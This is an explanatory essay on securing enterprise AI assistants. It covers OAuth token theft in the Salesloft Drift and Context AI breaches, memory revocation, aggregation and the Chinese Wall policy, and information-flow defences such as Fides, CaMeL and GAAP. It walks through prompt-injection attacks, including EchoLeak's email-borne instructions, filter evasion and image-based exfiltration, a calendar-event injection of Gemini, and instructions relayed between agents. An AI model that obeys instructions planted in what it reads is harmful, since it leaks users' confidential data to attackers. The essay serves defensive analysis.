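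Larsen told reporters that Google knew of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations", according to CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*. Salesforce said a small number of customers were affected. CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* counts nearly 40 companies that publicly disclosed they were affected, and includes Okta among the 700 targets although the attackers failed to get in. Okta later said that attackers compromised the applications of more than 700 organisations, but Google's figure supports only potential impact.

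Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, published a detailed timeline of what happened in its Salesforce account:

- On 12 August at 22:14 the attackers logged in with the stolen credential and listed the kinds of data available.
- On 13 and 14 August they studied the support cases, counted records and looked up how many requests Salesforce would accept.
- On 17 August they copied the text of the support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide it.
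- On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled every Drift token.
- On 23 August the two companies told Cloudflare.

An FBI alert confirms that the cancellation on 20 August ended the attackers' access through the Drift connection. By then they had held Cloudflare's support cases for three days.

Cloudflare could have lost the data even with the strictest sign-in rules available. Single sign-on and phone prompts take effect when a person signs in. Someone at each customer had approved the Drift connection once, and the token served as proof of that approval from then on. The attackers sent the token directly to Salesforce's API, which has no login page. Konthalapally writes in *When OAuth Tokens Go Rogue* that this completely bypassed multi-factor authentication.

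The security company Zscaler had stopped using Drift in July, for unrelated reasons. It planned to retire the token by the end of August, after checking that nothing still depended on it, but the attackers used it first. Zscaler's security chief, Sam Curry, told CyberScoop that the company cancelled the token as soon as Salesforce warned it, "even though it didn't really matter by that point". Salesloft had passed Zscaler's security questionnaire for suppliers.

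The Drift breach resulted from how the chatbot's supplier stored tokens, not from anything the chatbot did, so it is not evidence about how agents behave. Any program whose supplier stored tokens the same way would have exposed its customers.

### An AI supplier's stored connections

In June 2025, the start-up Context AI released a consumer workspace in which agents could act in a user's other applications. Context AI says in its *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026) that an intruder entered its cloud environment in March 2026 and probably took OAuth tokens belonging to some users. The intruder appears to have used one of them to get into the Google Workspace of Vercel, which hosts websites and applications.

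Vercel was not a Context AI customer, but at least one of its employees had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, which Vercel's settings allowed. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Workspace account, then their Vercel account, and eventually read some customers' environment variables, where applications often keep passwords and keys. The attacker could read only the variables that customers had not marked as sensitive. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October.

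Context AI had detected the intrusion in March, hired investigators and shut down the environment. It learned of the probable token theft only in April, partly from information that Vercel supplied. Shutting down a supplier's servers does not cancel tokens that Google issued. Google has to cancel them, either on its own initiative or at the user's request.

The same thing happens with suppliers that are not AI companies. *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026) reports that in June an attacker broke into the stored connections of Klue, a market intelligence service, and reached its customers' Salesforce data. Agents increase the exposure because an assistant that works across six applications needs a connection to each.

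Agents may also make theft harder to notice. Help Net Security's *The modern attack chain* (2026), apparently written by a vendor, describes attackers using an OAuth grant to enter an account, read mail and files, and move on to other systems, which agents increasingly do by design. The article's claim that OAuth tokens survive password resets and don't expire is too broad, since access tokens normally expire and applications set their own rules for refresh tokens. Still, a company should not count on a password change to end a connection.

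### Short lifetimes and tokens tied to their holder

The usual advice is to make tokens short-lived. Cloudflare's timeline suggests that if the stolen token had expired after an hour with no way to renew it, the attackers would have lost access on the evening of 12 August, after listing the kinds of data but before reading any cases. However, the export took only about three minutes, so attackers who expected the token to expire could have finished in time. Short-lived access tokens also offer little protection when the thief can renew them, and Konthalapally lists the refresh tokens Salesloft stored among the stolen material.

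A token can instead work only for the program that received it. Ordinary access tokens are bearer tokens, which means that anyone holding a copy can use them. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), an extension of OAuth, changes this as follows:

1. The program creates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the private one.
2. It proves to the authorisation server that it has the private key, and the server ties the token to the matching public key.
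3. With each request, the program sends the token and a freshly signed proof that covers the address it is calling, the kind of request, the time and the token itself.
4. The application refuses the request if the signature does not match the key tied to the token, or if the proof is old.

Mutual TLS does much the same at the network connection level. The program and the application each present a certificate when they connect, and the application accepts a token only from the program whose certificate the authorisation server tied to that token.

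David Bradbury, Okta's chief security officer, told CyberScoop that DPoP could have prevented the central problem in the Drift attack. That depends on where Salesloft would have kept the private keys. The attackers got inside Drift's cloud environment and could have taken the keys too if they had been stored with the tokens. Special hardware can sign with a key without releasing it, but an intruder who controls the supplier's server may still be able to use the hardware to produce signatures.

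Okta was actually protected by a simpler measure. It had told Salesforce to accept the Drift token only from the network addresses that Drift's servers use, and Okta's *The Salesloft incident* calls this the most important control in stopping the attack. Okta says the same rules protected it that autumn from a similar breach at Gainsight, another business software supplier. Few companies do this, because someone has to find out each supplier's addresses and test the limits by hand. This control would also suit an assistant in a supplier's data centre better than one that runs on employees' laptops and connects from wherever they are.

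These measures protect against theft but don't address the sales manager's move, because the assistant's supplier rightfully holds its tokens and would pass every check.

### Telling applications that something has changed

Applications that keep a session open after the manager moves often do so because nobody has told them about the move. The Shared Signals Framework, an OpenID Foundation standard, gives one service a common way to notify another of security events. Its Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines the events that concern sessions, including the end of a session, a change of password or other credential, and a change in what the identity provider says about a user, such as her role. The identity provider might send the customer database a signed message like this, in simplified form:

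```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "customer-database",
  "iat": 1791367200,
  "jti": "c41d70a2e9",
  "sub_id": "sales-manager",
  "events": {
    "session-revoked": {
      "reason_admin": "Moved to the product team"
    }
  }
}
```

The message identifies the user, so the database could use it to cancel every token it has issued in her name. These could include tokens that the identity provider has no record of, such as one for an assistant that she connected through the database's own consent page.

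But the application has to support the standard, and each application can respond to a message differently. It might close her browser session without revoking the supplier's refresh token. The identity provider also needs some sign that something is wrong. In the Drift attack, nobody's job, password or device had changed at Cloudflare, so its identity provider had nothing to report. Okta wants application suppliers to support shared signals, but Cloudflare learned that its data had been stolen when Salesforce and Salesloft contacted it.

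Sub-agents need their own signal because, as Zhou and Zhang point out, a sub-agent can continue after the agent that started it has changed its plan. They describe two systems that deal with part of this problem. MiniScope cancels the session tokens that depend on a permission when the user withdraws it. VERA keeps a graph of who has delegated what to whom, and an agent that several people share keeps its access as long as one independent chain of permission remains. If the contract-reading agent also works for the manager's successor, the company can remove the manager's link in the graph without interrupting the agent's work for the successor.

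### A new identity for each task

In Unmitigated Risk's *From Persistent to Ephemeral*, Ryan Hurst proposes giving an agent a new identity at the start of each task and letting it expire when the task ends, which would leave less access to withdraw. The agent must first produce evidence, signed by its cloud platform or hardware, that it is the expected program in an approved environment. A policy then turns this evidence, together with claims about the user and the task, into a short-lived identity. In Hurst's example, an agent working for an employee called Alice may sign documents and read her calendar for 30 minutes.

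Under this arrangement, the manager's assistant would request a new identity for its first task after she moved, and a policy based on her current department would not give it access to the client records. At most, she could keep her old access for the remainder of a 30-minute task. Permissions would not build up, because each task starts with none. A task that takes days, such as onboarding an employee, would need a way to renew its identity.

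In Hurst's design, the agent never holds the user's credentials. An orchestrator, the software that starts and supervises agents, stores the sessions for the user's connected accounts and attaches the right one to each approved request. This protects the credentials from a hijacked agent, but it also puts everyone's long-lived access in one place, as Salesloft did. Someone who broke into the orchestrator could take the credentials, unless the applications also tied them to their holder. A reader, Mark Novak, raised a different problem in a comment. If every task needs a newly certified key, the service that checks the evidence has to be almost always available, and the company has to secure and run it.

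Hurst bases his case partly on memory. He describes researchers who hid instructions in a calendar event that Google's Gemini read for its user. Days later, when the user said "thank you", Gemini followed them and turned on devices in the user's home. New credentials alone would not have prevented this, because the agent would still have loaded its old memory and the user had permission to control the devices. Hurst calls for isolation between sessions, which would prevent it, but the mechanism he details issues and expires credentials. To isolate memory as well, the company would have to start each task with an empty memory or decide entry by entry what carries over.

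### Data that has already left the application

Zhou and Zhang argue that what revocation can achieve depends on how far an operation has got. Suppose the manager loses her access at noon on Friday, while her assistant is working on new prices for the Rotterdam client:

- If the assistant has not yet read the price list, revocation blocks it.
- If it has read the list and saved a note, revocation has no effect on the note. The company needs separate controls on how the assistant uses the note and whom it may tell.
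- If it has submitted an email with the prices and the mail server hasn't delivered it, cancelling the assistant's token does not cancel the email. The mail service has to stop the delivery, and services differ in whether they can.
- If the client has received the email, nothing the company does to anyone's access will bring it back.

A refund can make up for an unauthorised purchase, but Zhou and Zhang note that nothing similar reverses a disclosure. A company can sometimes make the disclosed information useless. Cloudflare searched the text the attackers had copied, found 104 of its own API tokens that customers had pasted into support cases, and replaced them all. It found no sign that anyone had misused them. It could not replace the customers' names, phone numbers or descriptions of their systems. Vercel told customers to change their exposed keys before deleting a project or account,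 because a stolen key may still open another system after the deletion.

For notes in an assistant's memory, the company could check at each retrieval whether the user may still open the original source. The Rotterdam discount would then drop out of the manager's results when she lost access to the client's account. This only works if the entry records its source, the source still exists, and the application can check permissions quickly for every entry the search returns. Alternatively, the assistant could save a reference to the database record instead of the figure and look up the figure each time it needs it, so revocation would take effect normally. But an assistant that saved only references would lose much of what makes memory useful, such as a conclusion it drew from ten documents.

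### Deleting an entry and the summaries made from it

Suppose an administrator goes further and deletes the note about the Rotterdam discount. The assistant had already used it in a summary of the client, and then used that summary in an overview of the region:

```text
note 12: "Rotterdam pays 15% below list"  ---+
note 15: "Rotterdam dislikes phone calls" ---+--> client summary --> regional overview
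note 21: "Rotterdam renews in May"        ---+
```

Deleting note 12 does not change the summary or the overview. A model wrote each as separate text and may have worded the discount differently, so a search for "15%" could miss it. The next time the assistant updates the overview, it may copy the discount into another entry.

A program could find the affected texts if it recorded which entries went into each summary. Zhou and Zhang suggest linking generated claims to their original evidence so that a system can check whether the source supports the claim and had the authority to make it. A program could follow the same links from note 12 to the summary and the overview. Zhou and Zhang acknowledge that the links are hard to maintain when a model combines and rewrites claims from several sources.

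Once the program has found the summary, it can delete it or have a model rewrite it from the remaining notes. Deleting it also loses the harmless facts about phone calls and the renewal date. Rewriting it is possible only if the company kept those notes, although one reason to summarise is to avoid keeping them. The program then has to rewrite the overview using the new summary, because the old overview would reintroduce the discount.

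Without recorded links, the administrator has to read or erase everything the assistant wrote after note 12. When an employee changes departments, it may be easiest to erase the whole memory and let her tell the assistant again which preferences still apply.

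## Combining what separate systems hold

Even an assistant with no stored memories can combine, within one task, facts that a company keeps in separate systems. Suppose a sales manager asks why the Rotterdam client keeps postponing a meeting. The calendar shows that her own company's finance chief has met the same law firm four times this month. A shared folder contains a booking for two board members to travel to Rotterdam, and someone in an open chat channel has asked for a list of the client's patents. The assistant replies that her company is probably about to buy the client. She is allowed to open all three sources, and each application applied its access rules correctly, but the company had told only nine people about the planned purchase.

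The last of the six assumptions, that each application can decide on permissions by itself, fails when data from separate systems is combined. A collection of items can be more sensitive than any item in it, which database specialists call the aggregation problem. *A New Access Control Model*, a paper on data mining, warns that mining may expose unexpected results, so a company has to change its access rules when it starts to mine its data. An assistant does something similar whenever it uses data from several systems to answer a question.

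### The Chinese Wall

In 1989, Brewer and Nash, in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, gave a mathematical form to a rule that financial firms already applied to their analysts. An analyst who has seen one company's confidential plans must not advise its competitor. The policy groups files by the company they concern, and groups competing companies into a "conflict of interest class". In the paper's example there is one bank and two oil companies, A and B:

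1. A new analyst has read nothing, so he may open any company's files.
2. He opens Oil Company A's files.
3. He may still open the bank's, because the bank doesn't compete with an oil company.
4. The system refuses him Oil Company B's files from then on. Had he opened B's files first, it would refuse him A's.

Ordinary permissions depend on who is asking and what the file is. Here they also depend on what the person has already read, so the system has to record which files each person has opened.

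The sales manager's company could apply this to its own clients. If the Rotterdam client bids against a client in Antwerp, an assistant that has read one client's confidential terms would be barred from opening the other's. The customer database could enforce that by itself, but if the Antwerp terms are in the document store, the store would need a record of what the assistant had read in the database. Zhou and Zhang describe recent systems that keep such a history for agents, for instance by matching each new call against patterns in a graph of earlier interactions. These systems work only for calls that the monitor observes. The record would also have to last as long as the assistant's memory, because otherwise the assistant could keep notes on one client's terms and open the other's in a later session.

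The policy also restricts writing. Otherwise, one analyst could read Oil Company A's plans and copy them into the bank's files, where a colleague who advises Oil Company B could see them. Brewer and Nash prevent this by refusing write access to anyone who can read another company's confidential files. Kessler (1992) points out in *On the Chinese Wall Model* that under the original rule a user can get write access to only one object, and only early in the system's life. The sales manager's assistant reads from six applications and writes to most of them, so it would stop working almost at once under this rule.

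The policy also requires somebody to list the conflicts in advance. Somebody could list competing oil companies, but nobody would have thought to list the finance chief's calendar, a travel folder and a chat channel as a dangerous combination.

### Thirty routes between six systems

An agent connected to n systems can carry data from each one to the n − 1 others, which makes n(n − 1) directed routes. The sales manager's six applications have 30 routes, and twelve would have 132. Most are harmless, such as copying a client's address from the database into a calendar entry. The risky routes lead from confidential data to a channel that reaches outsiders. The table assumes that the company doesn't let employees share documents externally and has no guests in its chat.

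| Application | What it holds | Can an outsider put text in it? | Can it carry data out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | Clients' messages, internal discussion | Yes, by sending an email | Yes |
| Calendar | Who is meeting whom | Yes, by sending an invitation | Yes, in an invitation |
| Documents | Contracts, board papers | Yes, in a file that a client supplied | No |
| Team chat | Arguments about price | No | No |
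| Customer database | Discounts, account history | Sometimes, through a web form | No |
| Code repository | Unreleased features | No, if it is private | No, if it is private |

All six applications hold something confidential and two can reach outsiders, so five routes lead to mail and five to the calendar, which makes 10 of the 30 possible routes between applications. Allowing external document sharing would add five more. Disconnecting the code repository would close two of the ten, whereas preventing the assistant from inviting outsiders to meetings would close five. Restricting the exits is therefore usually more effective than restricting the sources. The count is only a rough guide, because it ignores how often the assistant uses each route and leaves out leaks within one application, such as forwarding an internal email to a stranger.

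The last three columns correspond to the capabilities that Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, considers dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can use the untrusted content to direct the agent to fetch private data and send it to them through the external channel. These capabilities can come from different tools, but the manager's mail provides all three.

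Willison advises users to avoid the combination because he doesn't trust filters. Vendors often claim that their filters catch 95% of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security. Later evidence supports him. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which attacks got past two combined defences every time and twelve other defences were about as easy to defeat.

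The trifecta is a good test for the risk of data theft, but an assistant without any external channel could still follow a hostile instruction to delete records. Removing any of the trifecta's three parts is also hard. The manager wants an assistant because it can use private data, and preparing for a client meeting means reading what the client wrote. The external channel is the easiest part to give up, but Willison warns that there are almost limitless ways to send data out, including loading an image or showing the user a link.

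### Files that were already too widely shared

Two different things can go wrong when an assistant searches everything its user may open, and they need different remedies.

Suppose someone in finance accidentally shared a salary spreadsheet with the whole company three years ago, and nobody noticed because nobody had a reason to open that folder. When a trainee asks the assistant what a regional manager earns, it finds the file in seconds. The assistant only made an existing permission mistake easy to find. The company should correct the permission, and it can leave the folder out of the assistant's search until then.

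In the discount-table attack, by contrast, every permission is correct and the harm comes from moving the data, so reviewing who can open which file would not prevent it. A company can tell the two cases apart by checking whether correct permissions in every application would have prevented the harm.

It is harder to establish how often over-sharing leads to harm. In experiments on shared memory by So and colleagues, agents could often reach other people's logins but seldom used them, so a count of over-shared files measures exposure rather than misuse.

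### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their mailbox, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats. In 2025 researchers at the security company Aim Labs found a flaw in it that they named EchoLeak. According to Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, an attacker only had to send an employee an email. The attack then worked roughly as follows:

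1. The employee later asked Copilot about some work topic, and Copilot retrieved the attacker's email along with internal material.
2. The email contained instructions to pick out the most sensitive information in Copilot's context and include it in a web address.
3. Copilot's answer contained an image with that address.
4. The employee's browser tried to load the image, which sent the information to the attacker.

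The employee did not have to click on anything or even open the email. Microsoft had a filter for injected instructions, but the researchers got past it by wording the email as if it were addressed to a person. Microsoft also restricted which sites the page could load images from, but the researchers found an approved Microsoft address that would fetch content from elsewhere, so a Microsoft service delivered the data for them.

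Ravia calls the underlying problem a "scope violation", in which text from outside the organisation causes the model to use data from inside it. This makes Copilot a confused deputy. He also writes that, to his team's knowledge, administrators could not have prevented the attack by changing any setting.

The flaw was serious, but there is no sign that criminals used it. Aim Labs told Microsoft about it in January 2025, Microsoft finished the fix in May, and the researchers published on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected, and *EchoLeak* (2025), a later case study, also found no exploitation outside the researchers' tests. Aim Labs sold protection against such attacks, which gave it a reason to present the flaw as the first of a new class.

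EchoLeak belongs in the route count because data could leave through Copilot without a tool for sending messages. Copilot read company data and displayed an answer, and the data could leave when the browser displayed that answer. An administrator who identified dangerous routes by listing the assistant's tools would have missed this one.

### Labels that travel with the data

Zhou and Zhang note that permission to open a document need not include permission to transmit it. An ordinary access rule stops applying once the assistant has the document's text, but information-flow control still applies. It labels data with its origin and sensitivity, carries the labels over to anything made from the data, and checks them before the data goes anywhere. The idea is much older than agents. *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls* (Sandhu, 1992) showed how an ordered set of labels could enforce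 Brewer and Nash's policy.

Microsoft researchers built Fides, which applies this to agents. As Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, explain, each piece of data has one label for who may read it and another for whether it is trustworthy. When the agent makes something new from several sources, only people who may read every source may read the result, and a single untrusted source makes the result untrusted. Suppose Alice, the client's buyer, wrote an email to the manager, and the manager shares the discount table with a colleague called Tom:

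| Item | Who may read it | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's email | The manager, Alice | No |
| The discount table | The manager, Tom | Yes |
| A briefing made from both | The manager | No |

The last row follows from the overlap of the two sets of readers:

{manager, Alice} ∩ {manager, Tom} = {manager}

Fides then enforces two rules in software outside the model. An agent may take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if untrusted data did not influence the decision. It may send data only to people who are allowed to read it. The second rule would stop the agent from sending Alice the briefing, however persuasive her email was.

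The briefing could not go to Tom either, although the manager might have a good reason to send it to him. Costa and colleagues therefore describe a looser arrangement, which allows a message if it meets either rule. If the manager asked for the briefing to go to Tom, and the model that plans the work had not seen the email's contents, the request counts as intentional. Under this arrangement, a hostile email could still influence the text of a message that the manager had asked the assistant to send. For example, a summary for Alice might contain prices if the assistant had used the discount table to write it.

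Neither rule solves the original aggregation problem. The manager may read the calendar, the travel folder and the chat channel, so under the labels she may also read the conclusion that her company is buying the client. Someone would have to recognise that the combination needs a stricter label than its parts.

### Planning before reading

Labels spread quickly. If the planning model reads one untrusted email, everything it decides afterwards is untrusted, and the assistant can hardly do anything. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, avoids this by splitting the work between two models, as PerMIT later did for memory. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the division. A privileged model sees the user's request and writes a program to carry it out, while a quarantined model processes the untrusted data and cannot influence the program's steps. For the Rotterdam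 briefing, the program might look like this:

```python
emails = mail.search("Rotterdam client")
terms = database.read("discounts", client="Rotterdam")
briefing = quarantined_model("Write a two-page briefing", emails, terms)
documents.save("Thursday briefing", briefing)
```

The privileged model writes all four lines before any email is read. A malicious instruction in an email can therefore spoil the briefing, but it cannot add a fifth line that sends the discount table to a stranger. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), the software that runs the program also tracks where each value came from and checks it against the company's policy before every tool call.

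This works for requests that state what to do, but not for requests like "sort this out" when the instructions are in an email. Costa and colleagues call such tasks data-dependent. Fides can handle some of them by keeping untrusted text in variables that the planner cannot see and asking the quarantined model a narrow question, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. The planner receives only "yes" or "no", which leaves little room for a hostile instruction.

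Zhou and Zhang object that a small answer can still decide something important. If the question is whether a draft is approved for release outside the company, a false "yes" is enough to leak it. Restricting the form of an answer can limit how much an attacker communicates, but it doesn't establish that the source had the authority to give that answer.

Fides also does not prevent indirect leaks. If the assistant invites Alice to a call only when her discount is below 10%, she could infer something about the discount from the invitation, although no message contains the figure. Costa and colleagues accept this because preventing it would mean blocking nearly every outward action once the agent has read something confidential.

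### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals in four simulated settings. Using GPT-4o, they counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent without label checks, and none on either the ordinary agent or Fides with the checks on. AgentDojo's own scoring counted a few successes, but they examined these by hand and judged that the attacks had been blocked or had done nothing the policy forbade.

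The checks also stop legitimate work. This table gives the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | Fides with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Team chat | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Compared with the unprotected agent, Fides lost between 16 and 46 percentage points. Some of this loss comes from the policy working as intended, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which is what an attacker would want. The office setting is the closest to the sales manager's work, and only 5% of its tasks were data-dependent, compared with more than 40% in banking and team chat. Her assistant might therefore lose less than the averages, unless she often forwards emails and asks it to do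 whatever they require.

Other losses came from the model's mistakes, such as confusing one variable with another. Better models make fewer of these mistakes. With OpenAI's o1, Fides completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

Kolluri and colleagues, who include several of Fides's designers, argue that this comparison is unfair to information-flow control. An unprotected agent in real use asks a person before each consequential action, but the benchmark counts its tasks as completed without counting the approvals. They put the loss from CaMeL and Fides at up to 30% of tasks and then measured how much of the work an agent could finish without asking anyone. They also built Prudentia, the planner that takes data labels into account, on top of Fides. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the results were:

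| Agent | Tasks completed with no approval | Approvals needed over all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before each consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Ordinary agent that asks only when a label check fails | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| Fides | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | About 17 |

Part of Prudentia's gain comes from having the rules in advance, which lets it avoid reading untrusted text it doesn't need. It can also ask the user to vouch for a source. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. But a user who vouches for a hostile email has approved everything in it. The figures assume that the user judges every request correctly. Consent fatigue makes that unlikely, although users may judge better when a system asks less often.

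In a second benchmark, in which agents used simulated websites, attackers diverted the ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and site. They never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals. The users' tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, so this was an easy test for a design that performs poorly when the agent must read before deciding.

This drawback has probably shrunk since Fides appeared in 2025, when GPT-4o was the main test model. Kolluri and colleagues tested models up to GPT-5, and Prudentia did especially well with GPT-5. All of these designs still assume that the tools can be trusted and that someone has labelled the company's data correctly. An over-shared salary file has a label that allows everyone to read it, so information-flow control would let it through.

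### Disclosures that return later

CaMeL tracks data within one program, and Fides and Prudentia track it within one task. Suppose the manager lets her assistant send the Rotterdam contract to an outside translation service. A week later, she asks the assistant to fetch the translation and share it with a freelance designer. The translation arrives as a new document from an outside service, and nothing connects it to the contract.

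GAAP, a system by researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles and Google, handles this case by keeping a log of what the user has disclosed and to whom. Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, give the example of an agent that checks its user in for a flight and is later asked to email the airline's confirmation to a friend. The confirmation may contain the passport number that the agent gave the airline. GAAP checks the log, marks the confirmation as possibly containing the number, and asks the user before sending it. It saves the answer and does not ask again about the same item and recipient.

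GAAP blocked every disclosure attack in its developers' tests, including some that succeeded against other systems, and reduced the share of completed tasks by at most 10%. It lets an agent revise its approach after seeing a result, whereas CaMeL's fixed plans do not, which Stanley and colleagues say makes CaMeL complete fewer tasks. GAAP also does not rely on the model or the user's prompt being free of attacks.

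However, GAAP protects only confidentiality. A hijacked assistant could still delete a client's record or accept a meeting, because neither discloses anything. GAAP is also designed for personal assistants, and relies on users to keep private data out of their prompts and refer to it by name. If an employee types a client's discount into her request, GAAP doesn't protect it. In a company, a long log might also lead to more questions, since anything returned by a service that has received many confidential documents could contain any of them.

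### Separate agents for separate systems

A company can also avoid tracking data by giving no single agent enough access to do harm. Suppose one agent handles mail, calendar and documents, and another handles chat, the customer database and the code repository. Each agent has 3 × 2 = 6 routes between systems, so the total falls from 30 to 12. Only four of those lead to mail or the calendar, down from ten, and none of the four starts at the customer database. A stranger's email could still hijack the first agent and get a contract out of the document store, but it could not get the discount table.

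This requires no labels or new software, and an administrator can check it by reading a list of connections. But the Rotterdam briefing draws on both Alice's emails and the discounts, so the manager would have to ask two agents and combine their answers herself, which is the work she wanted the assistant to do.

Letting the agents talk to each other would restore her convenience, but also many of the routes. Even agents that are individually well protected can pass on an attack. In the example in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, an attacker hides an instruction in a database. The agent that reads the database and the agent that coordinates the work both treat the instruction as untrusted. But if the coordinator includes the text in its request to a third agent, that agent may treat it as part of its instructions. Zhou and Zhang describe a fix, multi-CaMeL, which sends trusted instructions and tool data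 between agents through separate channels. A company may not realise its agents are connected. ServiceNow's agents, for example, could find and enlist one another by default. A shared memory would also connect agents.

Brewer and Nash warned of a related problem in 1989. If their rule were applied to each combination of a user and a program, a user could open two competitors' files by using two programs. Agents create the same problem if the company wants to keep the manager herself from knowing both clients' terms, since she could ask a different agent about each client. Separate agents are a sound defence against a stranger who hijacks one of them, but they do not limit what their shared user can learn.

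### An employee, a search engine and an assistant

An employee with single sign-on could always combine everything she was allowed to open. A company search engine makes this faster, and many companies had one before they had agents, so an assistant may not add anything.

| Who or what combines the data | Reads across systems | Might follow instructions in what it reads | Can send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
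| Employee | Yes, slowly | Sometimes, as phishing shows | Yes |
| Search engine that lists files | Yes | No | No |
| Search assistant that writes answers | Yes | Yes | It should not, but EchoLeak did |
| The sales manager's assistant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The objection is correct about over-sharing and largely correct about aggregation. A search engine would find the salary spreadsheet as easily as an assistant, and the remedy is the same. Banks needed the Chinese Wall because of what human analysts could work out. An assistant makes aggregation more common, because the manager did not set out to discover the purchase and would probably never have compared a travel folder with a calendar. But a curious colleague could have made the same discovery in an afternoon.

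The objection fails for the stranger's email. A search engine that lists files may index a hostile email, but it only displays the text. An employee might fall for the same email, but the sender would have to persuade her to look up the discount table and send it to a stranger, and most people would hesitate. The assistant reads every message, does not get suspicious in the same way, and can send the table before she opens her inbox.

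Copilot was closer to a search engine than to an agent when Aim Labs tested it. It answered questions and had no obvious way to send anything out. A company that is comfortable with its search engine should therefore reassess it when the vendor adds written answers, and again when the vendor adds the ability to act. Neither upgrade changes permissions in the mail system or the customer database, so a review of those permissions would find nothing new.
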